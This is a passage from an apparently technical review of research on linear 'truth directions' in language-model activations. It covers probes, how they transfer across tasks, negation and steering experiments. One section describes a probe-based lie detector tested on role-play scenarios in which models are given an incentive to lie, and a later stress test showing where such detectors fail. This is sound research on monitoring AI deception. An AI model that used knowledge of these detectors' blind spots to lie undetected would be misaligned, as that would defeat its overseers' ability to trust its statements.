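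The obvious candidate is the probability of the text. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 non-factual texts that ended in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish sentences, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where true sentences tended to be less probable. Probability therefore can't explain all the transfer, and Marks and Tegmark favoured the third explanation. They acknowledged that, with the statements they used, they could not distinguish truth from closely related properties such as being widely believed.

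### What the interventions add

Adding a difference-of-means direction changed LLaMA-2-13B's judgments far more than adding a logistic regression direction did. Marks and Tegmark explain this with an example. Suppose that truth lies along (1, 0), and that an irrelevant feature, which varies from statement to statement, lies along (1, 1). Subtracting the mean of the false statements from the mean of the true ones averages out the irrelevant feature and leaves (1, 0). Logistic regression instead moves away from the truth direction towards (1, −1), which classifies statements better because it is at right angles to the irrelevant feature.

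The table gives their results for difference-of-means directions. They only tried to change the labels of statements about Spanish words. As before, 0 means no effect and 1 means a full switch to the opposite label.

| Data used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
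| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Directions found from statements about cities or numbers changed the model's judgments about Spanish words, so the model seems to use the same directions across topics. But two of the results are hard to reconcile with a single truth direction.

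The direction found from likely and unlikely text was about as effective as some of the truth directions at making the model treat false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are strongly correlated in the Spanish sentences. If so, these sentences are a poor test of whether the model uses truth rather than plausibility, and repeating the experiment with true but improbable statements would be more convincing.

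The other awkward result is that adding "smaller than" sentences to the training data lowered the effect in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26, although it made the probe more accurate on Spanish words. According to the third explanation, training on opposites should cancel irrelevant features and leave a purer truth direction with a stronger effect. This happened with cities but not with numbers, and Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for the difference.

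### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

It was still unclear whether a probe trained on plain and negated sentences had found one truth direction or combined two narrower ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, addressed this with a simple model of an activation:

activation ≈ *μ* + *τ t*<sub>G</sub> + *τ p t*<sub>P</sub>

Here *μ* is the average activation for the statement's dataset, *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction *t*<sub>G</sub> points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction *t*<sub>P</sub> does so only for affirmative statements. For negated ones it points the opposite way, towards the false statements. Bürger and colleagues found both directions by minimising the squared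 error of this approximation.

For a worked case, let *μ* = (0, 0), *t*<sub>G</sub> = (1, 0) and *t*<sub>P</sub> = (0, 2):

| Statement | *τ* | *p* | Activation | Probe trained on affirmative statements: *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ | Probe trained on both: *h*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
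| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

For the affirmative statements alone, the difference of means is (2, 4), which gives the probe *h*₁ + 2*h*₂. This probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. With all four statements, the polarity-sensitive part cancels, so the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The resulting probe classifies all four correctly.

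A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along *t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>, while true and false negated statements differ along *t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>. The dot product of these directions is |*t*<sub>G</sub>|² − |*t*<sub>P</sub>|², so on negated statements the probe inverts if *t*<sub>P</sub> is longer, performs at chance if the two vectors are equally long, and works if *t*<sub>G</sub> is longer. Marks and Tegmark had seen all three cases in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for plain and negated city sentences were opposed in early layers, orthogonal in later ones, and eventually aligned. Under this two-dimensional account, *t*<sub>G</sub> grows relative to *t*<sub>P</sub> through the layers, so the shape of the subspace depends on the layer.

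The repair also requires enough negated statements. If only a quarter of the training statements in the worked case are negated, the difference of means is proportional to (1, 1), which still gives "Paris is not in Australia" a score of −1. The share has to exceed three eighths for the score to be positive. This may partly explain why adding some negations did not help Levinstein and Herrmann, although the classifier they tested was non-linear, so the calculation does not strictly apply to it.

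*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reproduced the pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. A direction found from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

### Whether the second direction is about truth

*t*<sub>P</sub> may not represent truth at all, so finding two directions does not imply two representations of truth. In the worked case, the activations of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have a positive *t*<sub>P</sub> component, and both sentences pair a city with its own country. *t*<sub>P</sub> could therefore represent whether the two names belong together, which is the association that Marks and Tegmark suspected of misleading their probes. Bürger and colleagues also found that comparisons such as "Fifty-one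 is smaller than sixty-two" separate along *t*<sub>G</sub> but not along *t*<sub>P</sub>, which fits this interpretation because fifty-one and sixty-two have no special association.

The same plane can also be described by one truth direction for affirmative statements, *t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>, and another for negated ones, *t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>. Bürger and colleagues preferred their own description because the number comparisons follow neither of these directions. That is a reasonable argument about the geometry, but it does not show which directions the network uses.

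Marks and Tegmark's interventions provide what is probably the best evidence that a network uses a general truth direction, though the evidence comes from one family of models and one set of test statements. The false statement "Paris is in Australia" is at (−1, −2). Adding (2, 0), the difference of means for plain and negated statements together, moves it to (1, −2). If the network uses *t*<sub>G</sub>, the statement's score rises from −1 to 1, the full distance from false to true. If it uses a separate direction for affirmative statements, the score rises only from −5 to −3, a fifth of the distance (it would be half if *t*<sub>G</sub> and *t*<sub>P</sub> were equally long). The Spanish statements in the experiment were all affirmative, yet the direction from plain and negated statements about cities had a larger effect than the direction from plain ones alone, 0.85 compared with 0.77 in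 the 13B model and 0.81 compared with 0.58 in the 70B model.

### How far the general direction reaches

Bürger and colleagues worked mainly with the assistant version of LLaMA3-8B, and found the same two-dimensional structure in LLaMA2-13B, Google's Gemma-7B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B. To look for further dimensions, they averaged the activations of true and false statements separately in each dataset and measured how much of the variation among these averages lay along a few main directions. One direction accounted for about 60 percent of the variation among affirmative statements alone, and two directions accounted for somewhat more than 60 percent when negated statements were included. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal a third important direction.

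That leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained, and some of it carries information about truth. After Bürger and colleagues removed *t*<sub>G</sub> and *t*<sub>P</sub> from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false sentences about cities, but it did not transfer to other topics. When they added sentences joined by "and" to the training data, the probe transferred to other such sentences and to sentences joined by "or". A general direction can therefore exist alongside narrower ones.

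They also built a lie detector from *t*<sub>G</sub>. It adjusts its cut-off depending on whether a statement is negated and scales its score by the statement's length. It was about 94 percent accurate on topics left out of training, no better than logistic regression. On sentences joined by "and" or "or", its accuracy fell to 75 percent, compared with 70 percent for logistic regression.

The most striking result came from 26 role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with a hidden termite problem. Each scenario had one version with an incentive to lie and one without. On 104 clear-cut replies, the detector was 95 percent accurate and logistic regression 79 percent. The detector transferred well from sentences about cities and animals, but the sample was small, and later results are less encouraging. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues,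 2026), which Bürger also co-wrote, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight earlier probes on them. Many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers followed the same persona prompt.

### More varied data and more capable models

If probes fail because they learn features peculiar to one dataset, then training on more kinds of data should help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* by training one linear probe on more than 40 datasets. These went beyond simple statements to include correct and incorrect answers, summaries and story endings. The hyperplane in the title is the flat boundary where a linear probe's score is zero.

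One probe was trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. In LLaMA2-7B-chat, its accuracy was 82 percent on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54 percent on eight other datasets. A probe trained on a large collection of datasets reached about 70 percent on the same eight, although the collection included no tasks of those types. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65 percent. For Mistral-7B, the best probe reached 77 percent.

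The number of tasks mattered much more than the number of examples. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. One would expect this if there is a shared direction and the main obstacle to finding it is that each dataset has its own misleading features.

But the probe read several activations at once. Liu and colleagues found which attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer, gave the most accurate readings for each training dataset, and trained the probe on the joined outputs of these heads. Its weights can combine several signals from different layers, so the results are evidence for some shared information about correctness, but weaker evidence that this information lies along one direction in the residual stream. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the information. Training the logistic regression probe on the test datasets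 as well raised its accuracy from 69 to 79 percent, so a good deal of the readable information was specific to particular datasets.

More capable models might also represent truth more consistently. Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better in larger models, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* examined this in eight Llama models. For each of six topics, it trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, at one layer per model. The table shows how many topics had an AUROC above 0.5.

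| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and assistant | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and assistant | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and assistant | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, assistant | 6 of 6 |

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* concludes that some models lack a consistent truth direction, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes. But according to the formula of Bürger and colleagues, a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones whenever *t*<sub>P</sub> is longer than *t*<sub>G</sub>, even if *t*<sub>G</sub> separates both kinds perfectly. A model with a perfect general direction can therefore fail this test, as in the worked case. The results may show that *t*<sub>G</sub> is more prominent in more capable models, not that weaker models lack it. An AUROC of 0.5 is also a low bar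 for calling transfer successful.

Other results in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* support a shared direction more clearly. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements, plain and negated, transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well to "or" on some topics. They also transferred to question answering. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones as a control, the AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The probes' ability to separate true statements from false ones therefore depended on something the model had learned.

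### How training could produce a truth direction

A network trained to predict text gets no direct reward for separating truth from falsehood. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) described in detail how it could still learn to do so. Their account assumes that false statements tend to cluster, so a model that recognises one falsehood should become less confident that the next claim will match what it has learned.

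They studied this in an artificial language where every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. One could read an example as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability *ρ*, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. If there are very many possible attributes, a model that works out which kind of text it is reading lowers its average prediction error on the last token by

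−*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*) bits.

The benefit is largest, at 1 bit, when half the texts are true. When 99 percent are true, it is only about 0.08 bits.

Ravfogel and colleagues found that a transformer with a single layer could learn to collect this benefit. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. When attention processes "capital of France", it adds a vector for the expected attribute, Paris, and subtracts one for the subject, France.
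2. When it processes the stated attribute, it does the reverse. It adds a vector for the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracts one for the attribute itself.
3. If the stated attribute is Paris, these four contributions cancel. If it is Rome, they do not, and the total includes vectors for France, Italy, Paris and Rome.
4. The activation is therefore longer after a false statement than after a true one.
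5. The network then normalises the activation by dividing it by its length, which shrinks everything else in it more after a false statement.

If the four vectors each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the leftover part has a squared length of 4 after a false statement and 0 after a true one. If the rest of the activation is a fixed vector of length 1, at right angles to all four, the total length is √5 after a false statement and 1 after a true one. Normalisation then shrinks the fixed part to about 0.45 after a false statement but leaves it at 1 after a true one, so a linear probe along the fixed vector can tell them apart. No linear probe can do this before normalisation, because the leftover vectors point in different directions for different statements. The shrinking also makes the network less confident about the next attribute after a false statement, which lowers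 its prediction error.

Training had two phases. In a version with 512 subjects and 99 percent true texts, the network memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. The truth direction appeared quite abruptly after about 7,500 batches, roughly when the network began to lower its confidence after false statements. Small transformers trained on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, went through the same phases.

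The mechanism gives some reason to expect a shared direction, because a mismatch lengthens the activation whatever the statement is about. However, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each network on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, and left transfer between kinds to future work. The artificial language also has no negation, so a statement in it is true exactly when its subject and attribute belong together. The mechanism could therefore equally explain *t*<sub>P</sub>. To produce *t*<sub>G</sub>, a network would also have to combine the mismatch signal with the presence of "not".

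The assumption that false statements cluster has only modest support. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, about 2 percent of the events were labelled "certainly false", and pairs of events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a bomb did not explode would count as containing a false event. The result is therefore not direct evidence of clustering among false statements.

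Ravfogel and colleagues also tested LLaMA3-8B on sentences about the languages people speak. The model gave the correct language about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. When they added the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences at layer 11, the probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false sentences. This supports the claim that the model uses a truth direction to control how much it relies on facts learned in training. It does not show that the same direction works for other kinds of fact, because the direction and the test sentences concerned the same kind.

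### How much fits on one axis

Vicidomini asked how much of the readable information about truth lies along one prominent axis in each of 14 small models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. The method uses pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". It subtracts the activation for one sentence from the activation for the other, which cancels what the sentences share, and takes the axis along which these differences are largest overall. Finding the axis requires knowing that the sentences in each pair differ in truth value, but not which one is true. The method uses labels only to decide which end of the axis means "true" and to choose the best layer.

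Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop and read the activation there. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, and a single axis seemed to capture nearly all the information, but that axis was partly separating different words rather than judgments about them.

On 250 pairs from CounterFact, the axis averaged an AUROC of 0.75 across the 14 models, compared with 0.83 for an ordinary linear probe. The gap varied widely. The table shows two models from each of four families, with the share of 200 CounterFact facts that each completed correctly.

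| Model | Facts completed | Axis | Linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, assistant | 40% | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2B, assistant | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |
| Granite-1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
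| Granite-3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |

Vicidomini argues that truth is close to one-dimensional for facts a model knows and spread over more dimensions for facts it doesn't, and reports that within each family the gap shrinks as the model knows more. The table shows this trend for the two Llama models but not for Gemma or Granite. The Gemma assistant completes slightly fewer facts than its base model but has a much smaller gap, which suggests that post-training may matter more than knowledge in this case.

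The kind of material had a larger effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the axis scored 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, and the linear probe scored 0.989. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the axis scored only 0.638 and the probe 0.841. Vicidomini attributes the axis's drop to the truth direction varying with the subject, so that one axis can only approximate several directions. Axes fitted to separate categories of fact did differ, and in a similar pattern across the 14 models.

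However, a linear probe also uses a single direction, so a gap between the axis and the probe does not show that truth needs more than one. The probe finds the direction that best separates true from false, while Vicidomini's method finds the one along which paired sentences differ most, and the two directions can differ when other features vary as well. One direction reached 0.841 on the mixture, but Vicidomini's comparison cannot show whether the two kinds of material share that direction or whether it is an average of separate ones, because the probe's training and test pairs came from the same mixture.

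## The evidence for separate truth directions

Researchers who doubt that neural networks represent truth along a single direction usually train a probe on one kind of data and test it on another. Many of their results come from probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct.

### Probes that predict a model's own errors

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families answer questions freely. They compared each answer with a reference answer and trained linear probes to predict which answers were wrong. The ten datasets included factual recall, common-sense reasoning, maths and judging the sentiment of film reviews. The probes used the activation at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In the assistant version of Mistral-7B, using this activation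 rather than the one at the last token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths.

Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets. Most scores were above 0.5, but the transferred probes rarely beat a measure of confidence that needs no probe, the lowest output score the model gave to any token of its answer. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. The researchers concluded that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms and no universal one, though they could not explain why transfer between TriviaQA and maths was better in one direction than in the other.

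The scores above 0.5 are even weaker evidence of transfer than they look. Orgad and colleagues recorded the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so no probe could score below 0.5, and a probe that tended to rank wrong answers above right ones counted as a success. Such a reversal would show that right and wrong answers still differ along the same direction, but the recorded scores don't identify which probes reversed.

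The comparison with confidence has a different weakness. Two measures can have the same AUROC and still make different mistakes, so a probe that only matches output confidence may still carry information that confidence lacks. Combining the two would show whether it does. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this for probes tested on the task they were trained on and found small but consistent gains. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations to output-based measures raised the AUROC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. Orgad and colleagues only subtracted one score from the other. Their probes clearly carried extra information within a task, since using a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some types of question. It is not yet known whether any of that information transfers to other tasks.

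### Seven tasks and their directions

Azizian and colleagues looked for a geometric explanation of failed transfer. They tested assistant models from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families on seven datasets: NQ and SimpleQA (general questions), TriviaQA and SQuAD (questions with a passage to read), BioASQ (biology), SVAMP (simple arithmetic) and GSM8K (longer maths problems). Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. Their main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and they report similar results about three quarters of the way through the network.

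Probes transferred among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but mostly not to or from biology and maths. The cosine similarity between probes was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks and above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ. Across all pairs, similarity and transfer had a correlation of 0.59. Azizian and colleagues say the differences in direction caused the failures to transfer, but a correlation cannot establish that, and this one leaves about two thirds of the variation in transfer unexplained. "Orthogonal" also overstates the difference between the probes in some pairs, since a cosine similarity of 0.4 would be far above chance.

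They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty on nonzero weights that makes most weights exactly zero. These were as accurate as ordinary probes, but for most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared fewer than 15 percent of the dimensions they used. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when several dimensions carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to use only some of them. Suppose that the first two numbers in every activation are both close to 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, but the first is slightly less noisy on biology and the second on arithmetic. A sparse probe for biology would tend to use only the first number, and one for arithmetic only the second. The two probes would share no dimensions and have a cosine of 0, yet each would work almost perfectly on the other task.

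*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) trained sparse probes on the neurons of Gemma 3 4B, using TriviaQA, BioASQ and a version of NQ. The probes for different datasets used sets of neurons that overlapped only partly, but each probe did better than chance on the other two datasets, including in transfers to and from BioASQ, which covers biology.

Azizian and colleagues put the idea of a single truth direction to a harder test by training a probe on six tasks and testing it on a seventh. It did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. A more complex probe, with 16 small networks and a component that chose among them for each input, did no better. Even the best weighted sum of the six single-task probes, found using the seventh task's own labels, fell short of the probe trained on that task. The best direction for a new task therefore does not seem to be a blend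 of the directions for other tasks.

Some information did transfer, however. With the usual cut-off, the probes trained on six tasks accepted on average 52 percent of the correct answers to the seventh and 34 percent of the wrong ones. A probe with no relevant information would accept the same share of each. The probes were far too unreliable to serve as error detectors, but the difference suggests that the directions have something in common.

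Two further results fit either a single truth direction or several. Adding up the weights of all seven single-task probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. Azizian and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions are perpendicular, because overlapping ones would interfere with each other. But seven copies of one direction add up to the same direction, so a model with a single truth direction would give this result too. They also found that activations cluster mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer is right. A constant shift for each task would produce such clusters without changing any AUROC, so each task may just need its own cut-off along a shared direction.

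### Layers, counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues avoided a complication of these experiments by having models process statements without asking them for answers. Their nine tasks require increasing numbers of steps. The last column is for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | What each statement claims | Where a probe for the task starts to work well |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One city's country | Early to middle layers |
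| F1 | The same, negated | Early to middle layers |
| F2 | Two cities' countries, joined by "and" | Early to middle layers |
| F3 | How many of two cities are in a country | Early to middle layers |
| F4 | How many of five cities are in a country | Late layers |
| F5 | How many of six cities are in each of two countries | Late layers |
| A1 | The result of one arithmetic operation | Much later than F0–F3 |
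| A2 | The result of two operations | Much later than F0–F3 |
| A3 | The result of three operations | Much later than F0–F3 |

A model can solve F3 by checking two facts separately, as in F2, even though F3 looks like a counting task. This may explain why F3 follows the pattern of the simpler tasks.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variance related to truth is explained by *t*<sub>P</sub> and *t*<sub>G</sub>, the polarity-sensitive and general directions of Bürger and colleagues. At layer 7, where city probes invert on negated sentences, *t*<sub>P</sub> explains about 38 percent and *t*<sub>G</sub> about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each explains about 33 percent. By the middle layers, *t*<sub>G</sub> dominates. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing rather than a lasting feature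 of how it represents truth.

At layer 25, where the model distinguishes true sums from false ones, the A1 probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0, F1 and F2. Arithmetic and geography have little in common besides truth, so this is good evidence for a shared direction, at least for statements that need only a step or two. Comparing cities and sums at layer 12 would misleadingly suggest separate representations, because the model barely distinguishes true sums from false ones at that layer.

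Transfer failed on harder tasks. A probe trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3, and one trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4. The arithmetic failure is uninformative because true and false statements in A3 are so intermixed that even a probe trained on them does poorly. If the model cannot work out whether an expression is correct, it has no representation of that expression's truth for a probe to find. The F4 result is more informative. A probe trained on F4 scored 0.82, so there is some information about the truth of these statements that the F3 probe misses. This could be a separate truth direction, but Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that statements get longer as tasks get harder, and that their probes may have learned features that only correlate with truth. They also did not check whether the model could answer the counting questions.

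The direction a probe finds also depends on the wording around a statement. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, probes trained with these instructions were almost perpendicular to probes trained without them in the early and middle layers, although probes trained with differently worded instructions agreed closely with each other. The instructions also improved transfer from arithmetic. With them, the A1 probe scored 1.0 on F0 to F2, and the A2 probe, which had transferred weakly without instructions, scored 0.96.

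Truth directions may only appear to come together when a model is asked to judge statements. After "Answer:", the model is about to produce a word such as "Yes" or "No", so the probes may be detecting the coming answer. All the tasks would share a representation of the answer even if the model had judged statements about cities and sums in completely separate ways.

A change of format can also make a probe fail at one layer but not at another. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe on plain text and applied it to text in a chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but performed at chance at layers 24 to 30. Someone who tested only the earlier layers could have concluded that the two formats have separate truth directions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting how one fixed direction scores in every condition, alongside newly trained probes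 for each. If the new probe works and the fixed one does not, the information is still present and only the way the model represents it has changed.

### Misconceptions and invented facts

Some pairs of datasets differ more in why their wrong answers are wrong than in subject. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared directions for correct answers in several models. In most of the models, the direction found from TruthfulQA was nearly perpendicular to those found from knowledge benchmarks.

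TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions, so its wrong answers often sound more plausible than the correct ones. In an ordinary test of knowledge, the correct answer usually sounds at least as plausible as the others. This difference alone could produce perpendicular directions. Suppose a model represents truth along (1, 0) and plausibility along (0, 1), with equally strong effects. If correct answers in the knowledge benchmarks are both truer and more plausible, a difference of means gives (1, 1). If correct answers in TruthfulQA are truer but less plausible, it gives (1, −1). The cosine between these two directions is 0, although the model has only one truth direction. The arithmetic is the same as for plain and negated sentences, with plausibility in place of *t*<sub>P</sub>.

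If this explanation is right, training on both kinds of data together should cancel out plausibility and leave a direction that also works on new datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report results of this kind. They trained probes on correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA and four other datasets, in 11 models. Probes trained on one dataset had an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on the others. After joint training on several datasets, the AUROC on held-out datasets rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in assistant models with at least a billion parameters. They conclude that the shared information was present and that the single-dataset probes failed because they pointed in the wrong direction.

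This conflicts with the poor results that Azizian and colleagues got from mixed training. The datasets differ, and Cho and colleagues' included no maths problems. The source of the answers may matter more. Cho and colleagues gave the models ready-made answers, as Liu and colleagues mostly did in their experiments with more than 40 datasets, while Azizian and colleagues used answers that the models had written.

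A model may also have no view on whether a statement is true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) mixed true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model cannot have learned whether a statement about an invented thing is true. Yet in 16 models, ordinary truth probes often confidently classified such statements as true or false, even after the probes were adjusted so that they could abstain.

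Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three probes, each to separate one class of statement (true, false or "neither") from the other two. They argue that if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis, the "true" and "false" probes should have a cosine near −1. The cosines were much less negative, especially for their own method, which also transferred best between subjects. They conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites.

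Probes for truth and falsehood can find directions that aren't opposite even when true and false statements lie at opposite ends of one axis, because each probe also has to exclude the "neither" statements. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 3). True and false statements differ only in the first number. But a difference-of-means probe for truth compares (1, 0) with the average of the other two groups, (−0.5, 1.5), and gets the direction (1.5, −1.5). The probe for falsehood gets (−1.5, −1.5), and the cosine between the two directions is 0.

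The results show that the "neither" statements do not simply lie halfway between true and false, since the two probes would then be exact opposites. Models apparently represent something else about these statements, perhaps that the facts are unknown or just that the names are unfamiliar. This also affects transfer tests. If one dataset is full of obscure facts and another is not, the model may represent many of the first dataset's "true" and "false" statements as "neither", and a probe trained on the second dataset will do badly on them whichever direction it found.

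Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether steering along each direction raised the probability of the correct word more than it changed that of a random word. The effect was 0.44 for their own direction, 0.41 for one found by the method of Bürger and colleagues, and 0.16 for a difference of means. The Bürger direction had almost as large an effect as the best one, although it transferred poorly between subjects as a probe. A direction can therefore influence a model's output even if it fails a transfer test.

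### Topic and difficulty

Datasets also differ in topic, and activations contain a lot of information about topic. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) tried to remove some of this information by using only the part of an answer's representation that is at right angles to the question's. The researchers trained detectors on TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ and tested them on BioASQ. Compared with the best detector that used the answer alone, this raised the AUROC by more than 10 points in all four models, and by 21 in one. Biology was one of the subjects that looked isolated in Azizian and colleagues' experiments, so at least some of that isolation probably came from how they read the activations.

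*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. It found that the directions for wrong answers in different datasets had cosines of at most 0.154, while directions computed within one dataset agreed about seven times as well. It considers whether this is because datasets contain different types of error or because they differ in incidental features such as prompt templates, and treats the contrast as evidence for the first explanation. But answers within one dataset usually share a template as well as a type of error, so the contrast fits both explanations. A better test would present the same questions in two templates, and two kinds of question in the same template.

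Difficulty is harder to remove because it predicts correctness. A model makes more mistakes about obscure people than about famous ones, so a probe can predict many errors by detecting obscurity alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much a probe of the activations improves on predictions made from the question alone. The models answered about 62, 33 and 20 percent of questions correctly in the paper's three categories. Overall, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than a simple predictor that used the category and other features of the prompt. Among the obscure questions, the probe was 2.5 points worse.

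A probe that detects how hard questions are is unlikely to transfer between tasks. The signs of a hard biology question differ from the signs of a hard sum, so the best directions for predicting errors would differ between the two tasks even if the model represented truth the same way in both. Pairing a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, as Cho and colleagues did with TruthfulQA, removes this problem because the question's difficulty is the same for both answers.

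### Judging a statement and judging one's own answer

A probe for what a model represents as true should match the labels almost perfectly on simple statements that the model correctly represents as true or false, but it need not predict which of the model's own answers are correct. Suppose the model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and represents all its answers as true. A perfect detector of what the model represents as true would give all 100 answers the same high score, so its AUROC for correctness would be 0.5. A probe can do better on these answers only by using something else, such as the model's confidence or the apparent difficulty of the question. Poor transfer between error detectors is therefore compatible with a single direction for what the model represents as true.

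Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated an answer's correctness from the model's own judgement of it. Four assistant models answered each maths problem and each question about film actors eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the same model in a separate prompt whether it believed each answer was correct, keeping only clear verdicts. Mistaken verdicts distinguish the two properties. A probe for correctness should score correct answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed, and a probe for the model's judgement should do the reverse.

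Lu first trained difference-of-means probes on correctness labels alone and tested them on the other subject. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probes scored the wrong but endorsed answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87 for this reversed order. Lu then estimated a correctness direction and a self-judgement direction, balancing the other property in each case. When transferred between maths and films, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93, while the correctness direction predicted correctness worse than chance every time, with an AUROC of 0.17 to 0.44. The pattern also held on two other question sets that Lu had not used to find either direction.

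Maths and factual recall were among the tasks that Azizian and colleagues found to be isolated from each other, but in these results a direction associated with the model's own verdict transferred between them in every model. Lu notes that this verdict may reflect familiarity, fluency or commitment to an answer as well as a check of whether the answer is right. The sample is also limited to questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, with a confident verdict each time.

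The below-chance scores do not mean that the activations lack information about correctness. Suppose a correct answer adds (1, 0) to the activation and a wrong one subtracts it, while an endorsed answer adds (2, 1) and a rejected one subtracts it:

| Answer | Activation | Correctness direction: *h*₁ | Another direction: *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
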